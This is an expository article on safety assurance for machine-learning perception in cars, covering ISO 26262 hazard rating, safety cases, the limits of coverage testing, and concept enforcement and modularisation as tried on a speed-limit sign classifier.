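# Safety assurance of machine-learning systems: concept enforcement, modularisation and runtime monitoring

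## What safety assurance asks for and why learned components are difficult

Safety assurance is the production of evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It developed over decades in aerospace, the process industries and other fields where a failure can kill. The main standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles is ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It originated with functions such as airbags and stability control. Engineers can specify in advance what an airbag controller must do, then read and test its code piece by piece. Many newer functions, such as detecting pedestrians in camera images, depend on machine learning. A training program derives these functions from examples and no engineer writes their rules, so much of the usual evidence is hard to obtain.

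Engineers try to close this gap in several ways. Concept enforcement means training or retraining a neural network so that chosen human concepts, such as a limb or a wheel, appear in its intermediate outputs and satisfy stated rules. Modularisation means dividing a learned function into parts with defined interfaces, so that an assessor can examine each part separately. A runtime monitor observes the model in operation and rejects or flags inputs or outputs that it classifies as unsafe.

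An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard treats removing all risk as impossible in practice. The standard aims to avoid unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the given context.

### Rating a hazard

The work begins with a description of the function as the whole vehicle performs it, without regard to the hardware or code that will carry it out. Engineers then list the ways in which the function could go wrong and place each one in ordinary driving situations. Where the combination could hurt someone, they have a hazardous event, and they rate it on three scales:

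- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure, the frequency of the driving situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability, the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how strict the development must be. Schildbach points out that the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the ratings. If no rating is zero, S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical results, including ASIL D for an airbag that fires without cause, B for a loss of the brake lights, and A for a failure of the rear lights on both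 sides.

Suppose an emergency braking system misses a pedestrian crossing a town street. The pedestrian may die, so severity is S3. Cars routinely meet people crossing in towns, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on whether a driver can step in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which documents a demonstration system for emergency braking, rates the controllability of a missed pedestrian as high because the driver can still brake. On the standard's scale that would be C1. The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. Without a driver who can step in, controllability becomes C3 and the sum rises to 10, which gives ASIL D. Schildbach expects this shift for automated vehicles generally.

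ISO 26262 rates hazards caused by malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, uses the same three rating scales.

These ratings depend heavily on judgement. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard assessments by certified safety engineers, all concerning cars that produce unwanted drive force. In one of them, a person crosses the road 33 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 km/h and already slowing. The engineers rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. A language model gave too little weight to the distance left for the driver to react, so it rated the event C3 instead of C1, which raised the result two levels to ASIL D.

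### The V-model and two kinds of fault

For each hazardous event, the engineers set a safety goal, such as preventing collisions with pedestrians. They then follow a development process that textbooks draw as a V. They refine the safety goal into functional requirements, and those into technical requirements, down the left arm. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the requirements it derives from. They build the hardware and write the software at the bottom, then test the product level by level up the right arm, against the requirements at the same height on the left. This process depends on requirements that are precise enough to test against.

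A product can fail because of random hardware faults or systematic faults. Random hardware faults occur at unpredictable times, such as when a logic gate gives a wrong value once or sticks permanently at one value. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, and ISO 26262 sets numerical targets, for instance no more than 10 such failures in a billion hours of operation for ASIL D. Systematic faults enter during design, through a mistaken requirement or a coding error, and recur whenever the conditions that trigger them are present.

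Software faults are systematic. Redundancy, the usual remedy for hardware faults, gives unreliable protection against them because, as Schildbach recounts, separate teams that write the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible. The standard therefore relies mainly on a disciplined development process, and the software methods it recommends grow more demanding with the ASIL. Faults in a trained network with fixed weights are systematic too. If the network misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time, and so will a second copy.

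### The safety case

The results of this work go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. For an automated vehicle, the operational design domain (ODD) describes that environment by specifying the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as certain road types, speeds, weather and light. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that safety guarantees no longer hold once the system leaves its ODD, and that in a complex environment it can be hard to tell when this has happened.

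Long arguments are difficult to check as prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams, usually in goal structuring notation (GSN). The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the authoritative definition. A goal is a claim that the argument must support. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. The branches end in "solutions", which are items of evidence such as test reports or proofs.

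Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, drew such a tree for neural networks while working at the car supplier Continental. Shortened and put into words, it runs as follows:

- Goal: the system that contains the network is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Goal: development followed the standard. Evidence: modularisation of overly complex networks.
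  - Strategy: argue over each network fault that could lead to a hazard.
    - Goal: safety mechanisms prevent, detect and mitigate the faults that remain.
    - Goal: the probability of a systematic fault in the network is low.
      - Goal: the network performs safely on a representative test set.
      - Goal: the network is robust to relevant changes in its input.
      - Goal: the network uses the correct concepts and relations. Evidence: concept analysis and enforcement, among other methods.

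An assessor reads the tree from the top and checks at every step whether the lower claims together establish the one above. A branch that ends without evidence is an obvious gap in the argument. The tree above is a template, so it lists methods as evidence, where a real safety case would need the results of applying them.

### How a neural network comes about

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A camera image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs x by numbers called weights, w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

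a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel. Their activations form a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The last layer's activations are the network's output, such as a score for "pedestrian".

Training sets the weights. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe the sequence in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Engineers collect examples and, for a task like this one, label each with the right answer. They choose a type of network and define a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. A training program then adjusts the weights to make the loss small. It usually does this by calculating which slight change to each weight would reduce the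 loss, making those changes, and repeating the process many times. The engineers keep some examples out of training and use them afterwards to measure generalisation, the network's performance on inputs that were not used in training.

Nobody who builds a learned pedestrian detector writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers use learning because any rule about pixels would fail on umbrellas, wheelchairs, long coats and people half hidden behind a van. They specify the examples, the loss function and a tolerable error rate, and training determines the detailed behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, includes this in its definition of an AI model, which draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted in Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*). The finished weights cannot serve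 as a specification either. The largest models have trillions of interacting weights, and an inspector who read them one by one would learn very little about what the model treats as a pedestrian.

Learned components therefore make the left arm of the V harder to carry out. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a requirement to identify all stop signs in an urban environment early enough for the car to stop comfortably. A test driver could check that, but it is much harder to say, and to justify from that requirement, how many images of which signs, in what light, the training data must contain, or how accurate the network must be. The safety researcher Philip Koopman sums up the difficulty as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues agree but think the problem extends beyond learned components, because nobody can list in advance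 everything that will happen on a public road, and a hand-written driving program would face the same incomplete requirements.

### Dangerous without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which are departures from the behaviour the designers intended, and assumes that the intended behaviour is itself safe. In the introduction to ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, ISO (2022) observes that systems which sense their surroundings can behave hazardously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and names machine learning as a particular concern. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, which means that the system works as built but is hazardous because its specification is incomplete or its performance is inadequate in certain conditions. The insufficiency may have no effect until a triggering condition occurs.

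Suppose a car that people drive both day and night has a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime images. One night, a woman in dark clothes steps into the road, and the detector's score for "pedestrian" stays low. The component that plans the car's path has no other information about her, so the car drives on. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) explains that decision-making software must treat the perceived scene as the truth, so a correct decision algorithm can produce unsafe behaviour. A diagnostic check of the hardware and code would find no fault, because the camera works, the processor makes no arithmetic error, and the software runs as its programmers wrote it.

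The specification can also be at fault. Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for someone who steps out between them. The specification did not require the car to account for hidden areas where a person might be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If the car relies on learned perception, part of the remedy is to label hidden areas in the training data, but the same omission would make a conventionally programmed car dangerous too.

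The boundary between systematic faults and functional insufficiencies is less sharp than the two standards might suggest. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them apart because they call for different measures. Schwalbe and Schels, who base their argument on ISO 26262, refer to systematic faults in the network where an engineer working from ISO 21448 would often refer to insufficiencies. A manufacturer has to deal with both, whatever they are called. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for BMW's first car able to drive itself under limited conditions. The framework covers hardware and software faults, performance limitations and insufficient specifications together.

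### Three ways a network fails

Schwalbe and Schels sort the failures peculiar to neural networks into three types.

Weak robustness means that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) shows a slightly altered image of a bus that a network labels "ostrich" and an altered road sign that a network labels "speed limit 45". Nolte and colleagues trace these abrupt jumps to the network's highly nonlinear calculation. The same nonlinearity lets a network approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs.

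A network may also have a wrong internal representation or wrong internal logic. To classify speed-limit signs sensibly, for example, it must detect digits and tell them apart. A network that relied instead on an accidental feature of the training photographs could still score well if the test photographs shared that feature. Schwalbe and Schels therefore want evidence about the network's internals as well as test results.

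Poor generalisation, the remaining type, comes from training data that do not represent the conditions of use. The daytime detector is one example. Hodge and colleagues add another, a traffic sign so rare that only a few training images contain it. The sign lies inside the ODD, but the network may never learn it. A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe, by contrast, lies outside the ODD, so the safety case does not cover it.

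Concept enforcement addresses wrong representation and logic. Engineers can use it to check whether a sign classifier uses digits, and to retrain it if it does not, but it cannot supply missing images of pedestrians at night. Modularisation addresses the same type of failure less directly. Schwalbe and Schels cite earlier work showing that the effort of a safety argument grows exponentially with the size of the network, and smaller parts with understandable interfaces are easier to inspect and verify. Neither approach targets weak robustness. Their tree covers robustness under a separate goal, which requires an argument over the relevant disturbances of the input.

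Runtime monitoring tries to stop the network's faults from causing harm without removing them, so in principle it can help with all three types of fault. It is best suited to poor generalisation, because a monitor can flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Some monitors also address robustness by testing whether the output stays stable when the input changes slightly. However, a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs gives no protection when the network has learned an ordinary-looking image badly.

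## ISO 26262 applied to a neural network, method by method

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. According to ISO, the current edition, from 2018, covers the software safety requirements, the architecture, the individual units and the tests of the finished embedded software. A unit is the smallest piece of software that engineers can test on its own, and a learned pedestrian detector would usually count as one. Much of Part 6 consists of tables that rate methods for each ASIL as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither recommended nor discouraged (o). For example, the 2011 edition rates running dissimilar programs in parallel to cope with errors as o at ASIL A and B, + at C and ++ at D.

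### How many methods carry over

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) worked out which of the standard's methods still make sense when the unit is a trained model. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) followed with a longer assessment, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Both works examine the 2011 edition of the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which ISO withdrew in December 2018, so their counts may not match the current tables exactly.

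The 2017 paper covers 75 methods, 34 of them for single units. It concentrates on those 34, on the assumption that programmers would still write the architecture. Some methods, such as fault injection, apply to a trained model unchanged. An engineer can break links in a network or alter its weights at random and observe the effect. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people step through the code by hand. About 40 per cent, or roughly 14 of the 34, do not apply. The rule against multiple use of variable names, for example, has no counterpart in a network. Many highly recommended methods carry over unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

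The 2018 report counts 83 methods in Part 6, again with 34 at the unit level. Salay and Czarnecki judged those 34 as follows:

| Unit-level methods | Number | Verdict for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Apply, though machine learning has few standard notations |
| Design principles, such as no recursion and limited use of pointers | 10 | Do not apply |
| Verification methods, such as inspection and formal proof | 8 | Apply in general, but depend heavily on a model that people can interpret |
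| Types of unit test | 5 | Four apply at least in part; the back-to-back test does not |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Apply as far as a specification exists |
| Structural coverage measures | 3 | Do not apply directly, but networks have similar measures |

These verdicts involve judgement. For example, sources disagree about back-to-back tests, which run a design model and the code made from it on the same inputs and compare the results. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018), which builds on the 2017 verdicts, lists them among the methods that need adapting, whereas the 2018 report rules them out.

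Salay and Czarnecki trace most of the difficulty to two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the unreadable weights. To estimate the damage, they gave each method m a weight R(m), 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it recommends it. They then calculated the share of the total weight that remains usable:

S = Σ C(m) × R(m) / Σ R(m)

C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 otherwise. If a table had two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one of the three, a highly recommended one, still worked, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. The published scores are averages over the four ASILs, with separate scores for verification, which examines the design and the code, and testing, which runs the software.

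| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector usually faces both obstacles. Any method that works despite both must also work despite each one alone, so the scores for such a detector can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

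### Inspecting the code

In an inspection, engineers read a program to look for mistakes. They might notice, for example, that a braking function treats a distance in feet as metres. A trained pedestrian detector also runs on ordinary code, but what it detects depends on its weights, and the same code with different weights could detect cats. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in cars, therefore lists inspection among the practices that would need special treatment.

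Inspection would be valuable if people could interpret the network. Salay and Czarnecki point out that an inspector could then spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. They accept only explanations that describe the network's actual reasoning. Some explanation tools instead learn to produce the reasons a person might give for an answer, which can sound convincing but have no connection with how the network computed the answer.

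Henriksson and colleagues asked two functional safety experts about the problem, and they suggested inspecting the training tools and the network's design instead. Such an inspection could reveal, for instance, a loss function that penalises a missed pedestrian no more than a false alarm, but it would not show what a particular network had learned from its images.

### Testing against requirements

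In requirements-based testing, engineers derive inputs and expected outputs from each requirement and check that the unit produces those outputs. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, lists the method as highly recommended at all four ASILs. For a learned detector, the method tests only the behaviour that the requirements specify.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose partial specifications, which are rules that every answer must obey even though they do not determine every answer. One such rule is that an object more than 8 feet tall is not a pedestrian. Another kind of rule is an invariant, a change g to the input I that must leave the output F the same:

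F(g(I)) = F(I)

Moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right or adding snow to the scene should not change the classification. Engineers can use such invariants to generate many new tests from labelled images.

Rules about body parts are harder to use. One such rule is that a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. A program that checks this rule must first find heads and legs among the pixels, and nobody can fully specify those either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Concept enforcement is one attempt to solve it by making the network itself signal the parts.

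Failed tests are another difficulty, because networks usually get some test images wrong. The standard accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures, but as Salay and Czarnecki read it, every failed software test is serious at every ASIL, because a programmer can correct any error on a known input. Engineers can add the images a network got wrong to the training data and retrain it, but according to the 2017 paper, a changed training set can produce a model with a very different internal structure. Evidence about the old model may no longer hold for the new one.

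A sign classifier can also pass a test for the wrong reason, such as relying on an accidental feature of the photographs. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, which again depends on being able to interpret the model.

### Choosing tests by equivalence class

Testers cannot try every input, so they divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few members of each. In ordinary code, the branches show where the classes lie. If a warning sounds above 130 km/h, speeds up to 130 km/h form one class and higher speeds another. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) applies this idea to undocumented compiled programs. The method expresses the classes as symbolic constraints, and a language model rewrites them as readable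 input ranges with example values.

A perception network has no such readable boundaries. Testers can define classes themselves, such as adults and children, day and night, or dry and wet roads, but the network may treat images in the same class differently. The slightly altered picture of a bus that a network labels "ostrich" belongs to the same class as the original under any description a person would give. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify the rest of its class correctly.

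Salay and Czarnecki keep the method but use it to specify the whole data set, including the training images. Every class must appear, and the more dangerous inputs need better representation so that their error rate is lower. The number of classes rises quickly, since six characteristics with four values each give 4,096 combinations. Estimating the error rate for one combination takes many images.

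### Measuring structural coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of branches that they take. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Low coverage is a sign that the program contains behaviour the engineers have never observed.

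An assessor can learn almost nothing about a network from these measures, because processing one picture of an empty road executes nearly all the code that any other picture would. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a replacement, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the network version of statement coverage. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached neuron coverage of 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent on three networks.

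A network can have a dangerous error even when tests achieve full neuron coverage. For example, a tiny detector might have two inputs between 0 and 1. The input s measures how closely an outline resembles a person, and b measures the scene's brightness. Two neurons calculate a₁ = f(s) and a₂ = f(b), where f again replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The detector reports a pedestrian if a₁ + a₂ − 1 > 0.

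| Scene | s | b | a₁ + a₂ − 1 | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pedestrian (correct) |
| Empty road by day | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | No pedestrian (correct) |
| Empty road at night | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.85 | No pedestrian (correct) |
| Pedestrian at night | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 | No pedestrian (wrong) |

With a threshold of zero, the daytime pedestrian activates both neurons, so this one test gives 100 per cent coverage. A finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides each neuron's range into k sections and counts the sections the tests reach. If each range is split in two at 0.5, the three scenes that the detector gets right reach all four sections. A team could therefore report full coverage and no failures without testing a pedestrian at night. Both measures miss this error because it arises from a combination of activations, and they are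 calculated for each neuron separately.

Other measures assess neurons together. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a family of measures, modelled on MC/DC, that check whether a change in one neuron independently affects a neuron in the next layer. Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together.

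Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that extra tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still help automated tools search for new tests.

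The link between coverage and safety is also uncertain. A 2019 paper gives its finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers for *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and still list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Salay and Czarnecki had hoped that such measures could serve the purpose of the original ones. The experts interviewed by Henriksson and colleagues thought full branch coverage of a network was irrelevant and wanted to know how sensitive the network is to disturbances. The later evidence supports the experts' view. Coverage can still reveal neurons that no test has activated, but a high figure gives an assessor little reason to believe that errors are rare.

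### Proposed changes to the standard

The 2017 paper proposes that ISO 26262 state the purpose of a method instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make programs easier to understand, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that increases clarity. This change would also remove the standard's bias towards languages such as C. That bias hampers other established styles of programming as well as machine learning.

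Another proposal is to restrict machine learning to individual components. Some researchers have trained a single network to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate parts for finding lanes or planning a path. Even if engineers found such parts inside the network, training on slightly different data could rearrange them, leaving an assessor with no stable components to examine.

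Salay and Czarnecki draft 12 new requirements for Part 6 and amendments to three existing ones. One new requirement, a decision gate, makes developers use ordinary programming wherever it can acceptably meet the safety requirement. Detecting every pedestrian within 10 metres needs machine learning because nobody can fully specify a pedestrian. Detecting every obstacle within 10 metres is a stricter requirement, but engineers can specify it precisely and meet it with suitable sensors and signal processing. If the car only has to avoid collisions, the programmed obstacle detector is enough.

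Other drafts require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case, and to show a causal connection between the features a model uses and its output. A pedestrian detector that used the average brightness of an image would fail this last requirement, even if brightness happened to correlate with pedestrians in the data. When their report appeared, Salay and Czarnecki described the content of many of the requirements as the subject of active research.

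### The 2020 survey and its open challenges

Schwalbe and Schels (2020) began *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems* from the same gap. They collected candidate methods and sorted them by phase of the life cycle. One example for each phase shows the kind of work involved:

- Requirements: engineers list the ways in which perception could fail, work out the effects and derive a safety requirement from each.
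- Design and training: engineers add a term to the loss function that grows when the network's answer breaks a known rule.
- Verification: a solver, a program that reasons about the network's equations, searches a range of inputs for one that violates a stated property. If it can rule out every input in the range, it has proved the property there.
- Validation: engineers check whether the requirements and tests were adequate in the first place, for instance with a long endurance run, which Schwalbe mentions in her later talk.

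The survey ends with several open challenges. Solvers needed to be more powerful, and developers needed better ways to build expert knowledge into a network. Nobody had a satisfactory way to show that data represented the conditions of use, or that redundant networks differed enough to avoid making the same mistakes. Methods for looking inside a network lacked guarantees that their findings were correct.

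Research at the time concentrated on the model itself. In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, Rabe, Milz and Mäder (2021) classified 52 publications by phase, counting some under more than one. They found 32 on training and checking the model, but only nine each on specifying the operating domain and on data. Twenty-three of the 32 contained a quantitative evaluation, compared with one of the nine on the operating domain.

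Researchers have since made progress on some of these challenges. Guo and colleagues review many methods for generating test inputs and choosing which ones are worth labelling. These methods help developers find gaps in their data but do not prove that the data are representative. There are also more ways to measure a network's internal activity, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends them beyond image classifiers. The guarantees are still missing, as the criticism of NLC shows. These recent works deal with testing, so they do not establish how far solvers, expert knowledge or model diversity have advanced.

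### The case for keeping Part 6

In a car that uses a learned detector, programmers still write the code that reads the camera, resizes the image and turns a detection into a braking command. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), of the safety consultancy exida, argue in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that learned components connect to this software and run on safety-related hardware, so developers must design, integrate and test them under ISO 26262 too. The standard's rules on managing changes and qualifying tools also apply to the training process. A separate standard for learned components would take years to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones.

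Radlak and colleagues assign the tasks that machine learning adds, such as specifying data sets, to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, with a lane detector as the example. Their scheme runs from the concept for the whole vehicle function to monitoring after the car is on sale. A developer must produce each required document or argue why the project does not need it. Assessors already know this structure, so they can easily notice missing evidence.

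Radlak and colleagues also cite the Waterloo assessments for the claim that 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit-level methods apply directly or after adaptation, although the 2017 paper's own summary gives a figure of about 60 per cent. They add that the assessments did not examine how well these methods deal with the failures peculiar to machine learning. For example, a resource usage test applies to a network unchanged and can show that the detector needs too much memory, but not that it misses people in the dark.

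## Speed-limit signs: finding concepts inside a network and using them to divide it

Schwalbe and Schels tried out part of their proposal on a small network that classifies traffic signs, looking for internal signals for the digits on speed-limit signs. Schwalbe and Schmid (2019), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, expected that engineers could write requirements about such signals and use them to divide a network into simpler parts.

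### Concepts as directions in a layer

A concept is a feature that people can name, such as a digit or a wheel. For an image x, let a(x) be the vector of activations in a layer with m neurons. This vector is a point in a space with m dimensions. Suppose that images containing a 3 mostly fall on one side of a flat boundary in this space and other images on the other side. The boundary, called a hyperplane, consists of the points where

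v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₘaₘ = t

The concept embedding is the vector v, which is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points towards the side with the 3s. An image counts as containing a 3 if v · a(x) is greater than the threshold t.

For example, a layer might have two neurons, with v = (0.8, 0.6) and t = 1.5. An image with activations (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so it counts as containing a 3. An image with activations (1, 0.5) scores 1.1 and does not.

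Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find v from example pictures. An analyst collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures for comparison. The analyst passes both groups through the trained network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's weights give v, and the network stays unchanged. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough for some experiments.

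Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), then measures whether the concept influences an answer. If h(a) is the network's score for "zebra", its sensitivity to stripes is

S = ∇h(a) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of v, with v scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

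Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, also locate the concept within the image. They study convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. Net2Vec marks the places where filter k's activation Aₖ exceeds a high threshold Tₖ, which only 0.5 per cent of its activations do. It then learns one weight per filter, so that the weighted sum predicts which pixels belong to the concept:

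M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ × [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights wₖ form the concept embedding. Fong and Vedaldi measure its quality by the intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

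Earlier work had looked for single filters that represented single concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that combinations of filters usually did better, by a factor of up to four for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the best number of filters for marking out a concept was 8 for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the 16-filter version as a baseline. Many filters also contribute to several concepts, so an assessor cannot label a network's neurons one by one.

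### Enforcing concepts

Schwalbe and Schels propose five steps for concept enforcement:

1. Identify the concepts and relations that matter for the task. Candidates can come from the scene descriptions behind synthetic training images, or from concepts that networks for similar tasks already use.
2. Define a formal language with these concepts and relations as its vocabulary.
3. Write rules in this language, such as that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian.
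4. Check the rules, automatically where possible, with a solver.
5. If the network breaks a rule, enforce it. For their intended use, pedestrian detection, Schwalbe and Schels favour retraining with counterexamples and a modified loss function.

The concept embedding connects the language to the network by adding an output for a concept such as "head" or "3", so that a rule can refer to it. This solves the grounding problem only if the output reliably indicates whether that concept is present.

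In their safety-case tree, Schwalbe and Schels divide the goal that concept enforcement supports into claims about representation (the network uses the essential concepts) and claims about logic (it reasons sensibly with them). They found many methods for inspecting a representation, such as generating pictures of what activates a neuron, but few that gave a number. One such number is the overlap between a predicted and a true concept region, but they do not say how high it must be for the representation claim to hold.

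### Splitting a trained network

Developers can fix the parts of a system in advance, for example by separating perception from route planning. Schwalbe and Schels instead want to find parts inside a network that has already been trained:

1. Identify the concepts that the network has learned.
2. Prune it radically, which means deleting connections with small weights.
3. Find the part that turns the image into concepts and the part that turns concepts into an answer.
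4. Split the network between them.
5. Evaluate the pruned and split network, and retrain some or all of it if necessary.
6. Assess the smaller parts separately.

Engineers can repeat the procedure on each part. In the safety-case tree, this work belongs to the branch on the development process.

In a divided sign classifier, one part would find digits in the image and the other would combine them into a speed limit. If only ten yes-or-no signals passed between the parts, one per digit, an assessor could test the second part on all 1,024 combinations. A real interface would be larger, because 30 and 80 share a zero and the position of each digit matters. Its signals would also normally be continuous numbers.

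The network can be split cleanly only if the named signals carry everything the second part needs. In an ordinary network, later layers also receive many activations that match none of the chosen concepts. Cutting the connections that carry these activations may reduce accuracy, but keeping them leaves the second part with inputs that nobody can interpret. Engineers would also have to measure the concepts again after any retraining in step 5.

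### The digit experiment

Schwalbe and Schels used 15 classes from a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, scaled to 48 by 48 pixels. Their classifier had four convolutional stages followed by three ordinary layers, and it classified 98.2 per cent of signs correctly. Five of the classes were speed-limit signs, and the digits on those signs served as concepts.

Schwalbe and Schels looked for each digit in the third convolutional layer. Net2Vec examines one position of the activation maps at a time, but a single position in this layer responds to too small a patch of the image to tell some digits apart. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5, for example, look alike. The two researchers therefore used a window three positions wide and four high. A weighted sum of all the activations in the window predicted whether it was centred on the digit, and these weights formed the concept embedding.

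They compared several loss functions for learning the weights. In some runs they first pretrained the weights on an easier task, telling windows with the digit from windows without it. The pretrained weights classified 91 per cent of windows correctly on average. The table gives the mean overlap with the true position of the digit 3 over ten runs:

| Loss function | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
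|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| The overlap measure itself, with its sign reversed | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the predicted and true regions were equally large, an overlap of 0.473 would mean that about 64 per cent of each lay inside the other, and an overlap of 0.094 would mean about 17 per cent. The layer clearly contains information about the digit, but the best embedding gives only its rough location.

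A low overlap can also mean that the search failed, even when the concept is present. The results of 0.473 and 0.094 came from the same classifier, layer and loss function, and only the starting weights differed. An engineer who tried binary cross-entropy without pretraining might have concluded that the network had no useful representation of a 3.

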